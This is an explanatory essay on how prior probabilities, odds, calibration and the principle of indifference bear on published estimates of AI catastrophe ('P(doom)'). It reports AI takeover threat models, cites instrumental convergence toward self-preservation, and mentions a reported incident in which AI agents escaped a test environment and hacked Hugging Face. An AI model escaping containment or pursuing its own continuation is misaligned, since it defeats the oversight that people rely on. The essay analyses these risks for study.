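# What counts as a neutral starting probability for AI catastrophe estimates

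## Starting probabilities and what an AI catastrophe estimate is

An AI catastrophe estimate is an estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's control over its own future. The usual shorthand is P(doom), which began among readers of the web forum LessWrong and reached the newspapers in 2023. Two people can accept every finding in the same AI research and still report 2% and 90%, and each may then call the other overconfident. Calling someone overconfident in this way implies that their estimate is too far from some baseline probability, but people who make the charge seldom say what their baseline is. One natural candidate is a neutral starting point, the probability someone ought to hold before looking at the evidence about AI, chosen to favour neither person's conclusion, though it is not obvious that such a number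 exists.

### How evidence moves a probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. A person's prior is their credence before they take a given body of evidence into account, and their posterior is their credence afterwards. Both terms are relative to the evidence being discussed, so a person's posterior after Monday's news is also their prior for Tuesday's news.

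The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for changing one's mind, then needs a single multiplication:

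posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a person starts with a 10% credence that a catastrophe is coming, then learns something that is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a posterior probability of 25%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, 100 of them headed for catastrophe. The evidence appears in 60 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900 (60% against 20%, a ratio of three). Someone who sees the evidence is in one of these 240 worlds, and 60 of them, or 25%, end in catastrophe.

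Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the credence, however alarming it feels. For example, if safe and dangerous AI systems write stories about killing people equally often, such a story is no reason to change one's estimate.

Odds also show how far apart the two people in the example are. A credence of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which is 441 times as high. If the two agree on the combined likelihood ratio of everything they have read, their prior odds must also have differed by a factor of 441. If that ratio is 3, for instance, one of them started at about 0.7% and the other at 75%.

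They could also have started from the same prior and weighed the evidence differently. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, pointed to a recent incident in which a group of AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His remarks appear in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the Guardian. Two readers can accept that the incident took place and disagree about what it indicates. One may think such a break-in is much more likely if AI is slipping out of human control, while the other may expect early break-ins in any future, including one where engineers learn from them and fix the problem.

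### Why the prior matters so much here

Strong evidence makes the starting point unimportant. If one person has a prior of 1% and another has a prior of 50%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves them to about 3% and 75%, which are still far apart. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 moves them to 91% and 99.9%, so they agree for most purposes. Insurers estimating the chance of a house fire have evidence this strong, so two actuaries who start with different guesses and study the same hundred thousand houses will reach nearly the same estimate.

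Nobody has such records for AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that estimates of it rest on theoretical arguments, expert judgment and scenarios that have never occurred, and that there is no standard method for producing one. Without past cases, there is no direct frequency to start from. A likelihood ratio like "three times likelier" is also a judgment, because measuring it would mean comparing what happened before past catastrophes with what happened when no catastrophe followed.

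Hinton's statements show how an estimate can rely on an unstated baseline. In a BBC interview in September 2026, he called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*. In the same interview, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. If nobody knows how to make the estimate, he must be ruling out 1% on some basis other than a calculation, and he does not identify that basis in the reported remarks.

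Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained more bluntly that month that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research. Hinton replied, in the Guardian interview that 凤凰网 covered, that he never meant the number as a forecast. He meant it to convey that the danger is real, and compared it to a 10% chance of a car rolling over, which would stop anyone from getting in. Huang has a point about the number's origins. But rejecting 10% as unscientific does not establish a lower figure, and anyone deciding whether to get into the car still needs some estimate of how likely it is to roll over.

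More discussion does not reliably close the gap. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study that brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved substantially toward the other, and they remained roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the study's best short-term questions was expected to remove only about one of those points. The groups may disagree about priors or about how to weigh evidence, and the study's headline numbers fit both explanations equally well.

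Outside a study like this, many people have not encountered the same arguments. Only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. So in some real disputes about P(doom), the people disagreeing do not have identical evidence.

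### Published figures and the events they cover

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe circulating in 2025 and 2026 range from below 1% to almost 100%. The table lists some of them with their dates. Evan Hubinger is a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Amodei's figure comes from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The Automatic AI Risks Outlook is a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. None of these figures, as reported, comes with an explicit condition such as "if someone builds superhuman AI".

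| Source of the estimate | Date | Figure | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | October 2026 | below 0.5% | AI kills about a billion people | by 2030 | Harford |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | October 2026 | below 5% | AI kills about a billion people | by 2050 | Harford |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade | Harford |
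| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | the coming decades | 凤凰网 |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | Axios |

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has the highest estimate in the range. Field gives it as 99%, Grey and Segerie as 99.9%, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, as 99.99%. These figures differ by less than one percentage point, but they correspond to odds of 99 to 1, 999 to 1 and 9,999 to 1. A person who started at the last figure would therefore need contrary evidence about a hundred times as strong to reach the same lower probability as a person who started at the first.

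Estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. Amodei's interviewer asked for his P(doom), which Axios explains as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei answered with the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes where everyone survives. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

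Definitions of "catastrophe" also vary. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and humanity can eventually recover, and reserve "existential" for permanent ruin. Forecasting projects often ask about catastrophes short of permanent ruin. The expert panel for LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, considered the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

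An event can't be more likely than a wider event that contains it. Extinction would kill far more than a billion people, so forecasters who give less than 5% to AI killing a billion people by 2050 must also give less than 5% to AI killing everyone by then. The probability of the wider event sets only an upper limit, so Amodei's 25% is compatible with almost any chance of extinction up to 25%.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separated these events in a 2023 blog post. He put the probability at 46% that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and at about 20% that AI will take over. The list that Grey and Segerie compiled gives only his 46% figure, next to Hinton's 10–20%. This makes Christiano look more than twice as worried as Hinton, but Hinton's figure is for extinction and Christiano's is for a much broader outcome.

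The two groups in the *adversarial collaboration* also gave closer estimates when the question covered a broad set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. The sceptics thought one particular disaster was unlikely this century, but they did not consider the future with AI safe.

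The period an estimate covers matters as much as the event, and it is easily lost when the estimate is repeated. Hubinger wrote of "the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, first quotes those words correctly and then restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the claim. The same yearly risk would give about 54% by 2100. Real risk is unlikely to be constant, since it probably depends on when much more capable systems arrive, but the calculation shows how the same opinion can produce a small or large number depending on the period. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers remarks that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years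 is not an extreme position in some circles. That is a far stronger claim than a 30% chance by the end of the century.

Estimates also differ in the conditions they assume. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes the probability of extinction this century from the probability of extinction if transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Someone who thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 40% chance of killing everyone if it does, could truthfully report either 40% or 20%, leaving aside any danger from weaker systems. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave an explicitly conditional estimate of 50% if someone creates artificial superintelligence.

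Reporters sometimes add conditions to an estimate. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) summarizes Hubinger's statement with the phrase "without proper safeguards", which does not appear in the sentence Hubinger posted. The phrase makes the figure conditional on people failing to act, whereas the original sentence is more naturally read as already allowing for whatever safeguards people will adopt.

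Together, these differences are large enough that one person could give both the 2% and the 90% without contradiction. A person might think there is a 50% chance that someone builds superhuman AI within ten years, and a 4% chance that, if so, it kills everyone before the ten years are up. That person's probability of extinction by AI within the decade is 2%, again counting only superhuman systems. The same person may believe that superhuman AI, once built, has a 90% chance of eventually leading to some very bad outcome, such as a lasting dictatorship. No prior is needed to explain the gap between the two numbers.

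Matching the event, the period and the condition does not remove every disagreement, however. The 20-point gap in the *adversarial collaboration* was between groups forecasting the same event by the same date. For a gap of that kind it makes sense to ask where a neutral person would start, and people have proposed several answers:

- The principle of indifference gives equal probability to outcomes that the evidence does not distinguish.
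- Maximum entropy picks the most spread-out set of probabilities compatible with what is known.
- A simplicity rule gives more probability to hypotheses that take less information to state.
- A base rate is the frequency of similar events in the past, used as the probability of the new one.
- A range, such as 1% to 50%, takes the place of a single starting number when the evidence is too weak to choose one.

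## What it means to call an estimate overconfident

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% and a friend calls it overconfident. The friend may mean that this person is poorly calibrated, with predictions that come true less often than the stated probabilities imply. The friend may instead think that 90% is too far from 50%, or too far above a base rate near zero, since no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Or the friend may have noticed that most people who have studied the question give much lower estimates. Each complaint needs different evidence, and the complaints can conflict. An estimate of 2% is close to a base rate near zero, but it is 48 percentage points from 50%, while 90% is only 40 points away, so anyone who judges overconfidence by distance from 50% should object more to 2% than to 90%.

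### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, events they give a 50% chance happen about half the time, and so on. Someone whose 90% predictions come true only 70% of the time is overconfident. To show this, a critic needs a long list of that person's predictions, each with a probability and a known outcome.

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. A speaker in a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute points out that a person can get it by giving everything a 50% chance. For instance, they could predict the answer to each yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. About half of the predictions would come true, which matches the stated 50%, but the predictions would be useless.

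Scoring rules reward forecasts that are informative as well as calibrated. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so its best value is zero. With natural logarithms, if the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores −2.3, a 99% forecast scores −4.6, and a 100% forecast scores minus infinity.

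Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 50% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

Some predictions about AI resolve within a year, so people can grade them. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of the year. The best score was 37.2%, so the prediction was false. The 75% is a test score, and the quoted prediction doesn't give a probability of reaching it, so we can count the miss against the forecaster's accuracy but can't use it to judge their calibration.

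Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025). This failed prediction is a reason to trust his later forecasts less, but the reviewer adds that a person can be overconfident, even "a serial doom-monger", and still be right. One failure is also far too short a record to measure calibration, and it doesn't establish the correct probability of an AI catastrophe.

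### Track records and rare events

Even a very long record may not show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Each forecasts a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a true chance of one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G?

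Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect F's advantage over G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are 1% of the total. On those events, F's average advantage is on the order of 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to about 0.0001 and 0.000001, respectively. Luck moves the scores much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1 per forecast. The number of forecasts needed is proportional to this variance divided by the square of the average advantage.

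These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so one may get luckier events than the other. If both forecast the same events, most of that luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those concern events with a true probability below 1%. A tester could also ask only about rare events. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that each have a true probability of one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were the right figure, there would be only about a 5% chance of that.

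So a tester can detect exaggerated estimates in a field with hundreds of similar rare events. But nobody can assemble 300 cases comparable to an AI catastrophe, and skill in other fields may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if an excellent election forecaster announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe the forecast. Their conclusion holds for AI mainly because comparable cases are missing, and less because of the arithmetic of scoring.

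They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates of rare risks upward. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of their range. A footnote explains that the best report is, more exactly, the mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The mean is about 1.1%, eleven times the value the forecaster considers most likely. Reporting the mean doesn't exaggerate the risk, though, because in 1,000 such situations, 900 would carry the small risk and 100 the large one, and about 11 would end in catastrophe.

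### Distance from other people's estimates

When there is no usable track record, people often compare an estimate with what others think. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, a writer describes a friend who knows how AI companies and their systems work and has often been right when the writer was wrong. The writer decides to take the friend's view of AI risk seriously, on the principle that people should adjust their beliefs toward those of others who are at least as likely to be right.

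This principle supports a charge of overconfidence only if the other people are reliable on this question and did not all get their opinions from the same source. Both conditions are hard to establish. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* accepts that a doctor reads an MRI scan better than an eight-year-old does, but suggests that their judgments of a coming apocalypse may deserve equal weight. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that worry about AI may draw people into forecasting. If so, agreement among AI researchers or among forecasters partly reflects who joined those groups.

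Whether an estimate seems overconfident also depends on whose estimates it is compared with. In a large forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. Among superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions such as geopolitics, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave 1% or more. An estimate of 5% is therefore unremarkable among the experts but very high among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in past research, but they think even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates.

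### Whether radical uncertainty is reassuring

A critic can also compare an estimate with a fixed number. If that number is near zero, the critic needs past cases similar enough to AI to justify it. If it is 50%, the critic needs to explain why ignorance justifies treating catastrophe as likely as not. Critics often offer neither and instead point to how little anyone knows about the future.

The economist Tyler Cowen makes an argument of this kind in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He writes that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start of their eras. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", and considers extinction by AI a distant possibility because "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".

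Cowen also explains why thoughtful people might arrive at high estimates by mistake. Destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society will hold together through great change, and the longer people reason from a blank slate, he argues, the more pessimistic they become. He still expects large disruptions from AI, supports work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and has funded some of it. He argues for going ahead because, in his view, the stable period most Americans have lived through is ending anyway, and AI at least offers immense benefits in return for the upheaval.

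Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The "safe uncertainty fallacy" is to reason that a situation is completely uncertain and that therefore "it'll be fine". Alexander tries three ways of repairing Cowen's argument:

- Things that kill all humans are very rare, so the estimate should stay near zero without strong evidence. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody has any experience with such a thing, and this is no reason to feel safe.
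- There are perhaps a hundred possible futures and extinction is only one of them, so it gets 1%. By this reasoning, anyone could make the starship safer by thinking up more things that the aliens might want, such as uranium or religious converts.
- A claim has zero probability until someone proves it. Alexander recalls doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

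Alexander's summary leaves out part of Cowen's case. Cowen never says that everything will be fine, and his point about standing still concerns the alternatives, so it could apply even if the risk were fairly high. His remark that destruction is easy to describe is also a good reason to distrust long arguments for doom. But someone who trusts those arguments less still needs a number to fall back on, and "distant possibility" isn't a number. Alexander asks whether it means 33%, 5–10% or 1%.

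Cowen's agnosticism has another gap. Many specific scenarios could lead to extinction, and if a thousand of them each have a 0.03% chance, and no two can happen together, they add up to 30%. Many scenarios could also lead to survival, so we can't work out how likely extinction is just from knowing that every detailed scenario is unlikely.

Alexander's own baseline is 50%. He writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it that probability, and that anyone with a different number needs to argue for it. His estimate for extinction by AI was 33%. But 50% isn't automatically neutral, because dividing the probability equally among more than two outcomes gives each one less than 50%.

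More recently, Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that the investment advice he got from them was mostly optimistic, and that some of it, such as buying shares in Nvidia, paid off well. This is some evidence that they understood how fast AI would advance, but it is little evidence about extinction, because someone who expected AI to go wonderfully would have bought Nvidia too.

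### Success or failure by default

Uncertainty can also push an estimate upward. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, contains a dialogue between Alice and Bob about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI smarter than humans. Alice gives a high estimate because people are on track to build AGI, nobody knows how to control it or persuade everyone not to build it, and every plausible scenario she knows of leads to an AI takeover. Bob answers that people are bad at predicting new technologies, so her estimate should be much lower. The dialogue doesn't specify numbers because people have the same disagreement over different ranges. In one conversation, Bob's side said 0.5% and Alice's about 10%, while in another the figures were 10% and 90%.

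The author thinks Alice and Bob may be equally uncertain, and that their real disagreement is about what happens when things don't go to plan. Commercial flying is a "default-success" activity because, after decades of safety work, a crash usually takes several independent failures at once. Writing an unfamiliar program is a "default-failure" activity because the program usually crashes the first time, and after the programmer fixes one bug, a second is enough to crash it again. Rocket test launches and computer security are similar, and in security an adversary is also looking for weaknesses. If a security chief believes a company's system is insecure, pointing out that the chief doesn't fully understand the system is not reassuring.

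The essay also gives an example of a confident prediction that came true. In February 2020, some people put the chance that covid would be a disaster at about 90%. They got many details wrong, but those details did not matter much to the outcome.

One commenter objected that nobody can conclude that failure is the default without a model. The usual model, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random goal, is exactly what people like Bob dispute. The commenter could just about accept 50-50 as a default that needs no model. Another commenter compared AI to a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. Bob may doubt that anyone can make the chemical, or that it would react at all, without thinking that the bomb would be easy to defuse. The author agreed that default failure needs supporting reasons, and that the essay alone shouldn't persuade a sceptic to adopt a high estimate.

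The objection applies to Bob too. If he thinks uncertainty should lower the estimate to 0.5%, he is also relying on a model, because he is assuming that AI development is more like flying than like writing a new program.

### Mixing a model with a baseline

A formula makes the disagreement easier to locate. Let m be the probability of catastrophe according to a person's model, meaning the arguments they find most convincing. Let w be their trust in the model, expressed as the probability that it is right. Let b be the baseline, the probability of catastrophe if the model is wrong. Their overall estimate is then:

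p = w·m + (1 − w)·b

Suppose Alice's model gives 99%, and Bob persuades her that it has only a 50% chance of being right. Her new estimate depends on the baseline:

| Baseline (b) | Calculation | Overall estimate (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.001 | about 50% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 | about 75% |
| 95% | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95 | about 97% |

Alice accepts the same amount of doubt in each row. That doubt halves her estimate with the lowest baseline but lowers it by only two percentage points with the highest. For his objection to be complete, Bob therefore has to tell her both that she might be wrong and what she should expect if she is.

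The essay sketches someone whose model gives 99%, who admits that the model is "almost certainly wrong", and who still ends up at 90%. This person expects most technical surprises to make things worse, but leaves some room for helpful ones, such as faster progress in safety research or more government regulation. If "almost certainly wrong" means that the model has a 10% chance of being right, the model contributes only about 10 percentage points to the total. The baseline, which is the person's estimate if the model is wrong, must then be about 89% for the total to reach 90%. A critic who refuted the model would therefore lower this person's estimate by only about one percentage point.

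Bob's figures also require strong opinions. With a baseline of 0.1%, he has to give Alice's model a 10% chance of being right to reach 10%, and a 0.4% chance to reach 0.5%.

The baseline in this formula differs slightly from a prior, because someone who discovers a mistake in Alice's argument still knows that companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans, and may reasonably worry about that more than about an average new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. People have to supply both w and b by judgment.

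### How much evidence an extreme estimate takes

The essay also claims that 90% is "not actually much harder to achieve than 10%", because the baseline extinction risk for a new technology is close to zero. It adds that someone who says 30% already relies heavily on their own reasoning and needs to trust it only a little more to say 90%.

One way to test this is to measure evidence in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 is worth about 1.6 bits.

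| Starting estimate | Final estimate | Change in odds | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 111 times higher | 6.8 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 81 times higher | 6.3 bits |
| 0.1% | 30% | 428 times higher | 8.7 bits |
| 30% | 90% | 21 times higher | 4.4 bits |
| 90% | 99.5% | 22 times higher | 4.5 bits |
| 0.1% | one in a million | 1,001 times lower | 10.0 bits |

The claim about 30% is partly right. For someone who starts at 0.1%, reaching 30% takes about twice as much evidence as going from 30% to 90%. But that second step still takes 4.4 bits, equivalent to nearly three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The claim about 10% is much weaker, because going from 10% to 90% takes almost as much evidence as going from 0.1% to 10%.

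Both comparisons start from a probability near zero. Someone who starts at 50% would reach 90% after 3.2 bits of evidence for catastrophe and 30% after 1.2 bits of evidence against it, so for them 30% is a mildly optimistic conclusion.

People who study these risks disagree about what probability to start from. The essay gives 0.1% as a reasonable first reaction to the idea of AI catastrophe. Garfinkel, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers about 10% a reasonable first reaction to several possible threats to human survival. Someone who starts at 10% needs 6.3 bits of evidence to reach 90%, and someone who starts at 0.1% needs about 13.

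Very low estimates need evidence too. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs more evidence to get down to one in a million than to get up to 30%. Alexander criticised such estimates in 2015, after readers complained that an online calculator didn't let them enter a chance of AI risk below 0.01%. One of them put the chance of human-level AI within the century at one in a million or less. Alexander cited trivia experiments in which people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time. He argued that to justify that much confidence about future technology, a person should be able to make a million similar predictions and expect only one mistake.

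He made an exception for people with a reliable model. Anyone can say that a particular lottery ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, because they know how many tickets there are and how the draw works. The trivia experiments therefore show that feeling certain is a poor reason for giving a tiny probability, though a reliable model can still justify one.

The mixing formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a person's model puts the risk at one in a million, they are 99% sure of the model, and their baseline is 1%. Their overall estimate should be about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the model's estimate. To keep it at or below two in a million, they would have to be about 99.99% sure of the model. They could avoid this by choosing a baseline near one in a million, but then they would need to defend that baseline.

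### The near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares

At the other extreme, Yudkowsky told a reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter, according to the New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. Moving from 90% to 99.5% takes about as much evidence as moving from 30% to 90%. Under the formula, even someone who is 90% sure of a model that makes catastrophe certain needs a baseline of 95% to reach 99.5%.

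The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, is that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*). The claim is conditional, so like Geoffrey Irving's 50%, it doesn't account for the chance that nobody builds one.

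The philosopher William MacAskill describes the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, for example 1% to 40%. In an exchange with Rob Bensinger, who defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all the safety work people might do will be insufficient, including work done with the help of roughly human-level AI. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares chose to emphasise a very strong claim that they fail to justify, when much weaker claims would support most of the decisions they care about.

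Other reviewers also accept that the danger is real but don't share the book's certainty. The reviewer for Lawfare lists three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. *Book review* (2025), on the blog Bayesian Investor, finds the authors overconfident in dismissing certain safety strategies. The reviewer cites the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that distinguished elderly scientists are usually right when they say something is possible and usually wrong when they say it is impossible. By that rule, the warning that AI could kill everyone deserves more trust than the claim that a given strategy can't prevent it. Another critic multiplies the probabilities of several separate stages and arrives at 2.6%.

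In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives two reasons to doubt that destruction is nearly certain. Designers might be able to make a superintelligence humble and cautious, so that it seeks others' approval before acting. Superintelligent AIs might also be worthy descendants of humanity. The first reason lowers the probability of extinction, while the second mainly concerns whether replacement by AI should count as a catastrophe.

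Defenders of confident predictions reply that a final outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 communications strategy* gives the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Similarly, people can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human opponent without being able to predict its moves. These examples show that near-certainty about an outcome can be reasonable even when the details are unknown, but both rest on a great deal of evidence. Physicists have measured half-lives many times, and Stockfish has an enormous record of games, while nobody has observed a contest between humanity and a superintelligence.

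Bensinger's argument for pessimism doesn't depend on predicting exactly how AI will develop. He thinks the baseline risk is high because researchers would probably fail even if Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong about the speed of progress. In his view, alignment researchers have interesting philosophical ideas but lack the technical understanding they need, so slower progress would help them only as much as having ten years instead of one would help alchemists turn lead into gold. MacAskill is more hopeful because he expects people to use each generation of AI systems to help align the next, slightly stronger one.

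A commenter on the exchange reversed MacAskill's question by asking why anyone should be confident that the safety work will be sufficient. That is a fair challenge to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, but a weaker one to someone who puts it at 40%, since that person is not confident of success either.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their policy proposals require near-certainty. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they write that even someone who can say only "maybe it's fifty-fifty" has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. They also warn against reaching that figure by comparing the number of happy and gloomy stories, because this doesn't engage with the arguments on either side.

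## Equal probabilities and the choice of how to divide the outcomes

Scott Alexander's 50% baseline for a statement he knows nothing about is the simplest use of the principle of indifference. The principle applies to a partition, which is a division of the possibilities into outcomes of which exactly one will occur. If a person has no evidence favouring any of the n outcomes, each gets a probability of 1/n, so two outcomes get 1/2 each. But people can usually divide the same possibilities in several ways, and the probability of an event can depend on which division they choose. This problem, called partition dependence, is the main reason to doubt that 50% is a neutral starting point for AI catastrophe.

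The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli formulated an early version, the "principle of insufficient reason". Pierre-Simon Laplace later defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of "equally possible" cases. He explained that these are cases "whose existence we are equally uncertain of" (quoted by the philosopher John Norton in *Ignorance and Indifference*, 2008). The economist John Maynard Keynes named it the "principle of indifference" in 1921, and immediately warned that it "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions".

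### Why it works for dice and cards

A fair die is a cube of even density, and a vigorous throw makes its starting position irrelevant, so nothing in the process favours one face over another. Norton distinguishes this physical symmetry from ignorance. With a fair die, every fact that favours a six has a matching fact for each of the other faces. A person who has never examined the die doesn't know of any such facts. If someone has secretly weighted the die, that person still has no reason to prefer one face, but 1/6 would be a poor guide to how often a six comes up.

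Cards work the same way. A new pack is in a known order, and people shuffle it to make that information practically useless. Wikipedia's *Principle of indifference* notes that some expert blackjack players can follow the aces through a shuffle, so for them the cards are not equally likely.

Suppose two coins are lying on a table and we want the probability that exactly one shows heads. There could be zero, one or two heads, which suggests 1/3. But if we keep track of which coin is which, there are four outcomes, and two of them have exactly one head, which suggests 1/2. If somebody tossed both coins fairly, the answer is 1/2. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton imagines that the coins belong to a collector's display. A collector would probably want to show both sides, so one head and one tail would be very likely. The right answer depends on how the coins got there, and someone who doesn't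 know that can't find the answer by counting outcomes.

### The book, the cube and the chord

Keynes's simplest counterexample is a book that nobody in the conversation has seen. We have no more reason to expect its cover to be red than not red, so the probability of red is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the probabilities of black and blue are also 1/2. But the cover has only one colour, so the probability that it is red, black or blue would be 3/2, which is impossible.

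The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 feet. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of 1 foot or less? Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, works it out by length and by area, and Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, by length and by volume. Together they give three answers:

| Quantity | Full range | Range for a side of 1 foot or less | Probability |
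|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 feet | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 square feet | 0 to 1 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cubic feet | 0 to 1 | 1/8 |

A cube has a side of 1 foot or less exactly when each face has an area of 1 square foot or less, and exactly when its volume is 1 cubic foot or less. All three rows therefore describe the same event.

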